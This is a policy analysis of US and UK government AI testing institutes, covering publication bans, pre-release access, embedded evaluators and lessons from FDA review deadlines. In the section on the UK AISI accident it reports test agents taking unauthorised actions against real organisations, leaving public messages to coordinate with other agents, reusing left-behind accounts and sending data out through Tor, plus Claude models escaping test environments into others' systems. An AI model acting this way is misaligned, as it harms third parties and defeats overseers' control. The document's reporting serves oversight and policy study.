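CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House has been developing for some time. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI with him, according to CNA. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

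Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The records of its two new managers lend some support to each view. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI needs more resources. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

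Britain's experience suggests that closeness to government can help. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer, the British institute has more influence across its government than CAISI does in the US. UK AISI has still published results that embarrassed the companies it works with.

CAISI's position is more awkward, because Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An engineer who tells CAISI about an unfinished safeguard may now be telling people who could ask the company to delay the launch. If this makes companies less open, CAISI will find fewer flaws and find them later.

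### What each institute publishes

The order to stop publishing came in June 2026 and was supposed to apply while officials carried out that month's executive order. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the executive order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, no matter who ran it.

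The secret review framework was ready by 1 August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November, the Associated Press reported. It did share the credit for UK AISI's July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and in October it helped write ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, one is to confirm that the problem is contained before agents resume work. Neither document contained unfavourable findings about a particular American model.

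UK AISI's blog lists about 40 posts from February to late October 2026, including evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute has also said that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. This criterion is vague, but it lets a company judge whether to expect a test and allow time for one. The American threshold is classified, so a company has to ask whether its model will be tested.

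Publishing has little effect on whether a company fixes a particular flaw, because the testers report flaws to the company privately, but it does help others. In June, UK AISI released parts of its testing software and a guide for other organisations to build their own systems, which it described as "building their own AISI". A company that runs similar tests can fix the obvious problems before it hands over the model, which leaves the institute's testers more time for the difficult ones.

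On 12 October UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the challenges the institute thinks frontier companies face, the technical practices it thinks they most urgently need, and how it will develop those practices with industry. UK AISI can't enforce this advice, so it can delay a launch only if a company chooses to follow it. Such advice can influence a model long before there is a finished version to test. It is also the only help an institute can offer with models that a company never plans to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

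### The accident at UK AISI

UK AISI's worst failure was in securing its own tests. In July 2026, agents it was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

These runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

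The institute responded quickly to the alarm on 28 July, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked.

According to UK AISI's own account, a badly written task led the agent in some runs to believe that it couldn't succeed without going outside the test. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and broke the rules anyway. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

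It now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. Besides the live monitoring and task checks described earlier, it began auditing old tests for behaviour it might have missed and planned an independent review with METR. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

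There had been hints that the institute's systems needed attention. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and identified a human operator. On 7 July it described using AI models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. But the July agents didn't need a technical weakness, because they were allowed onto the internet.

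The companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. UK AISI's accident is therefore weak evidence that a government tester is less careful than a private one. It is also a poor basis for comparing UK AISI with CAISI, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research and the public might not hear about an accident there.

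Poor security can cause delays if testers have to stop in the middle of a test, as UK AISI did, or if a company hesitates to hand over a model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting or revoking outside testers' access to models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the arrangements vary enormously between countries and companies. Agreed rules would make theft less likely and save time before each test.

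Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of common testing standards between the two institutes. If each institute wants its own version of a biology test, a company's engineers have to support both. Each institute could reduce this work by accepting some of the other's results, but it can't easily rely on tests it isn't allowed to see.

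### America first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it. De Zoete wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. UK AISI had also been left out of pre-release testing of Claude 3 in 2024, although ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model for which this had happened.

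Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share their new models with Britain until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

If so, the policy had not always kept Britain out. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Testing second seems to be a problem mainly when the American review leaves the British no time before the launch.

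Suppose the Americans need 20 days, the British need 10, and the company plans to launch 20 days after the model is ready for testing. If the two institutes work at the same time, both finish by the launch date. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, their test ends 10 days after the planned launch. The company can delay the launch or launch without the British results. It will probably launch without them, since both tests are formally voluntary but only the American government can take the model off the market.

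The American rule is therefore more likely to worsen testing than to delay launches. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. If it had received the model only after the general release, OpenAI would have learned about those weaknesses when criminals could already look for them. The US government understandably wants the first look at technology with military uses, but it could usually get that by starting a few days earlier.

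On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan also said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies "to retain access", so ministers evidently thought they might lose it.

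In November UK AISI tested both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so Britain had not lost early access permanently. It had certainly missed early access to one model in September, and may have missed it for three more. Narayan was careful not to promise that Britain would keep this access. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

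### Sharing the work

Companies and lawmakers set up several arrangements in 2026 that could relieve the institutes of some work, or move it out of the busy weeks before a launch. They differ a good deal in what they could delay and enforce:

| Arrangement | What it could delay | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Training or a launch, if the company acts on a warning | Nothing directly, but evaluators can publish their concerns |
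| Internal controls under the White House accord | Training, staff use and launches | The company's own rules |
| External auditors under the accord | Little, unless the company waits for an audit | Nothing in law |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Little, because they are annual | A legal duty to have an audit |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of finding problems early. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

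If these evaluators raise a concern while a model is still in training, the company may have months to deal with it. The evaluators could also examine models that the company builds only for its own research, if their agreements cover such models.

Anthropic compared the METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings or leave. The Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

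Elon Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). They have the expertise, but a company that tests a rival's model learns about an unreleased product and benefits if the launch is delayed. This seems a worse way to avoid delays than hiring METR.

The White House accord relies mostly on the companies. Each is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the results. Of these measures, the internal controls could cause the longest delays. OpenAI tightened its own controls after the Hugging Face break-in and now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these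 requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and that the company has sometimes paused internal training. No institute is known to have slowed research in this way.

The external auditors are less likely to delay a launch, because the accord asks them to assess a company's controls, which they can do between launches. It is unclear how demanding they will be. The accord doesn't say who chooses them or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

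The accord also has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that President Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The companies' deadlines will at least make it easy to see who is late. Besides setting dates for the auditors and minimum standards, the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams by the end of the year, and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January, according to CNA (2026).

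Illinois has gone further and become the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must have one every year from 2028. A company can schedule the audit away from its launches, so the audit itself needn't delay them.

However, an annual audit is too slow to test individual models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026, so an auditor who arrived in December would have found three of the four already superseded. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether the company follows its own procedures, such as giving testers the access it promised.

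Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also hiring their own evaluators. Government can run the tests that need secret knowledge, which an ordinary auditor can't do, and it can check the auditors. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a licensing system for the organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. With its small staff, CAISI could inspect a handful of audit firms far more easily than it could test every new model, and it wouldn't have to fit the inspections into the week before a launch.

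## What drug review shows about speed and safety

Hardly anyone has measured how government testing affects AI launches, but researchers have studied how review affects medicines for decades. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress passed a law to speed up FDA reviews, and researchers still disagree about whether the faster reviews harmed patients.

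People on both sides of the AI debate bring up the FDA. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's frontier AI to the snake oil sold before the government regulated medicines. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes supporters of AI licensing, who point out that drug makers already need permission. It also quotes opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who attack the idea of an "FDA for algorithms". AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong reason to obey a regulator that controls whether they can sell anything, while rich technology companies can budget for fines.

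### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new drug on animals, then on people. The human trials usually begin with a small one in healthy volunteers to check for basic toxicity, followed by trials in patients to test whether the drug works. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that the human trials typically last five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them never win approval.

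The company then sends the FDA its results in an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. FDA staff check the evidence and decide which patients may take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects. It can require more trials, add a boxed warning (the most serious kind) to the label, or take the drug off the market.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system "approval regulation" because it combines compulsory testing with a power to block the product. They note that most of the cost comes from the experiments, and much less from the agency's decision. The 1992 law mainly affected the last step, in which the FDA reads evidence the company has already gathered. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, run many of their own tests, so they gather less evidence when they are short of time or staff.

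### What the user fees bought

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency agrees to a goal of deciding 90% of them by a deadline. If it misses too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadline was originally 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to 10 months.

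Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months per drug, to the law, and most of that reduction came in the first five years. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives longer times, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, but the percentage fall is almost the same.

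*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known estimate of what this speed was worth. It uses drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate that earlier access was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. The paper treats the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, as equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimates that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that were later withdrawn, even assuming that the law caused every withdrawal and that nobody benefited from the drugs.

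The life-years gained are dollar gains converted at $100,000 per year of life, so they include the companies' extra profits. The consumers' gains alone are 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the estimated loss.

The estimate of harm is less reliable than the estimate of benefits because it relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most go unreported. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that went on sale in 1999, shows how much this can matter. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Epidemiologists estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. At about 16 years of life lost per death, that comes to roughly 630,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the law's benefits.

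An FDA official disputed the Vioxx figures. Even if they are right, they are evidence against faster review only to the extent that a slower review would have kept the drug off the market or limited its use, and nobody knows whether it would have. They would still show that one mistake with a very popular product can outweigh years of benefits from speed. The same is true of a mistake with an AI model that has hundreds of millions of users.

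### Would fees work for CAISI?

The law is good evidence that a regulator with more reviewers can work faster. By 2024 the FDA's application fee was about $4 million, according to *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*. If CAISI charged that much per model and tested five a year, it would collect about $20 million, twice its current budget. The fee would be small compared with the cost of building a frontier model.

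But drug companies pay because they can't sell anything without a review. An AI company could refuse to pay for a voluntary test and launch anyway, unless it feared how the rest of the government would respond.

More staff would also help only where a shortage of testers causes the delay. They could test several models at once and check results faster, but they would help little when a company hands over its model three days before launch or a hacking test takes 42 hours to run.

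Fees could also make a tester too friendly with the companies that pay it. The FDA sets out its goals in a "commitment letter" before Congress renews the fees, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the industry since the law passed. UK AISI already worries about preserving its relationships with AI companies, even though it doesn't depend on them for money. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for more testers itself.

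### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The deadlines may themselves have reduced safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA hurried to approve drugs shortly before their deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA researchers challenged the result, and Carpenter later did a larger study of the question.

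*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the rate did not peak in the sixth month.

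The study then compared the safety records of 337 drugs from the deadline era. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

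One possible explanation is that reviewers rushed the final steps. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels" at the end of a review. A drug can be worth approving and still hurt people if the label gives the wrong dose or doesn't warn about a dangerous combination. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers less often after the deadlines took effect.

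Another explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline. Those difficult drugs might have caused more problems however long the review took. The 2012 study compared similar drugs to try to account for this, but it could match them only on recorded characteristics.

*Time Enough for Safety*, a reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and more controls, the reply found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, published in 2017 by the same three researchers and two others, used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and also found no link between the timing of the review and safety. But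 these drugs had only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers worked for the FDA, which had its own reputation to protect, though they also had access to better records than outsiders do.

Another study from 2017 supported Carpenter. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted official safety announcements as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings, for a total of 123 events. Treatments approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events as other treatments. But those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

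The quickest reviews produced the safest drugs, which would be odd if speed itself were dangerous. Those drugs were probably the easy cases, which supports the idea that hard cases pile up at the deadline. Rushing could still be part of the explanation, because hard cases also suffer most when a reviewer runs out of time.

Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. The researchers knew of no formal year-end target at any of these regulators, and they think reviewers simply wanted to finish pending reviews before the year ended.

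Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, although December's drugs didn't appear more novel or complicated than the rest. The researchers estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure how many people the same drugs helped, so they don't conclude that the rushes did more harm than good.

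The evidence on whether the 1992 law made drugs less safe overall is more reassuring. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the law and found no significant difference in how often they received boxed warnings. So faster review doesn't seem to have made drugs much more dangerous. Rushing to meet a deadline probably makes some decisions worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

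### A fixed window for testing AI

The same danger could arise if AI testers always got a fixed number of days, such as the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 order. The final steps would be the easiest to cut short, and these include checking whether the model cheated and trying to break the repaired safeguards.

A fixed window also gives too little time to the models that need the most testing. Suppose four models in five need 10 days of testing, and the fifth does something alarming and needs 25. A 14-day window is longer than the first four need but 11 days too short for the fifth. Giving every model 25 days would solve this, but it would waste 15 days on each of the other four.

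A better rule would set a 10-day window and allow an extension of up to 15 days if the testers find a specific problem and describe it in writing. If each company hands over its model 10 days before launch and waits whenever the testers ask for an extension, the average delay is three days. UK AISI's tiers of testing follow much the same reasoning. Extensions should require a written reason because officials could otherwise use them to hold up a company they dislike.

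However, a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, whereas a company can launch an AI model before a voluntary tester has finished. Because an institute doesn't approve anything, it has less reason than the FDA to rush out a favourable decision, but it is more likely to end up with an unfinished test. If that happens, it should list the tests it didn't finish.

The December findings suggest that abolishing formal windows wouldn't remove the pressure on testers, who would still face launch dates, holidays and a queue of other models. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review. An institute could similarly retest a model a few weeks after launch if the first test was rushed.

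### How AI differs from drugs

Carpenter, who led the deadline studies, and Ezell think that copying the FDA without changes would work badly for frontier AI. Drug regulation works partly because everyone can identify the product. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, even if the FDA changes the drug's label, but an AI company can change a model's training, tools or filters at any time. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, and a regulator would have to decide whether they were one product or two.

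Models also go out of date much faster than drugs. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.5 for a 10-month review when the model was ready in April 2026, it could have expected an answer in February 2027. By November 2026, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Drug reviewers also know many of the harms to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and reviewers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. A trial can compare the harm with the benefit to the same group of patients. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the chance that an AI model will help someone shut down a hospital's computers. The people harmed may never have used the model, and the attack might spread far beyond its first target. Testers can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into, but there is no agreed number at which it becomes too dangerous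 to release.

This makes approval harder to design, but other differences make mistakes easier to correct. In Downing's study, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and Anthropic turned the model off on the evening of the government's order. When a company can watch how people use a model and switch it off within hours, it needs less certainty before launch, at least about harms that build up slowly. But an AI that broke into hundreds of companies overnight could do its damage before anyone reacted.

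Open-weight models, which American testing mostly leaves out, are even harder to withdraw than a drug, because pharmacies can return their stock but developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A short delay also usually does less harm in AI than in medicine. Most of the benefit that Philipson and colleagues estimated came from patients and companies getting drugs months earlier. A patient waiting for the first drug for a disease may have no other treatment. OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-5.5 during the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6.

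### The FDA comparison in 2026

In June 2026, four days after the government restricted Fable 5, *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) asked readers to imagine a United States with a large drug industry but no FDA. One company warns that its new cancer drug cures at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. The government offers to check drugs before release but insists that the check is voluntary. The company skips it and sells the drug, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no drug regulation to extremely strict regulation.

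Ball's story explains well why a government with no established procedure might overreact, but it is less fair to Anthropic as an account of the Fable case. According to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. The voluntary process in the June order didn't exist yet. The government was also reacting to a research report about a possible danger, whereas the imaginary drug had already put people in hospital.

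President Trump's order rejected an "FDA for AI" by ruling out compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still brings the government closer to one, because it calls for a benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. The Center considers this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order.

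A benchmark is only part of what the FDA has, though. The order didn't create a staff of reviewers like the one that drug fees pay for, and it didn't legally require companies to submit evidence. Because the benchmark is classified, AI companies also can't prepare for it as drug companies prepare for a trial.

The Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, argued in July that the system the White House had created in practice might be worse. It considers the FDA's approval process deeply flawed, but the FDA at least must base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks, under powers that Congress defined. Cato also expects a system set up by Congress to give public reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get Fable back on the market.
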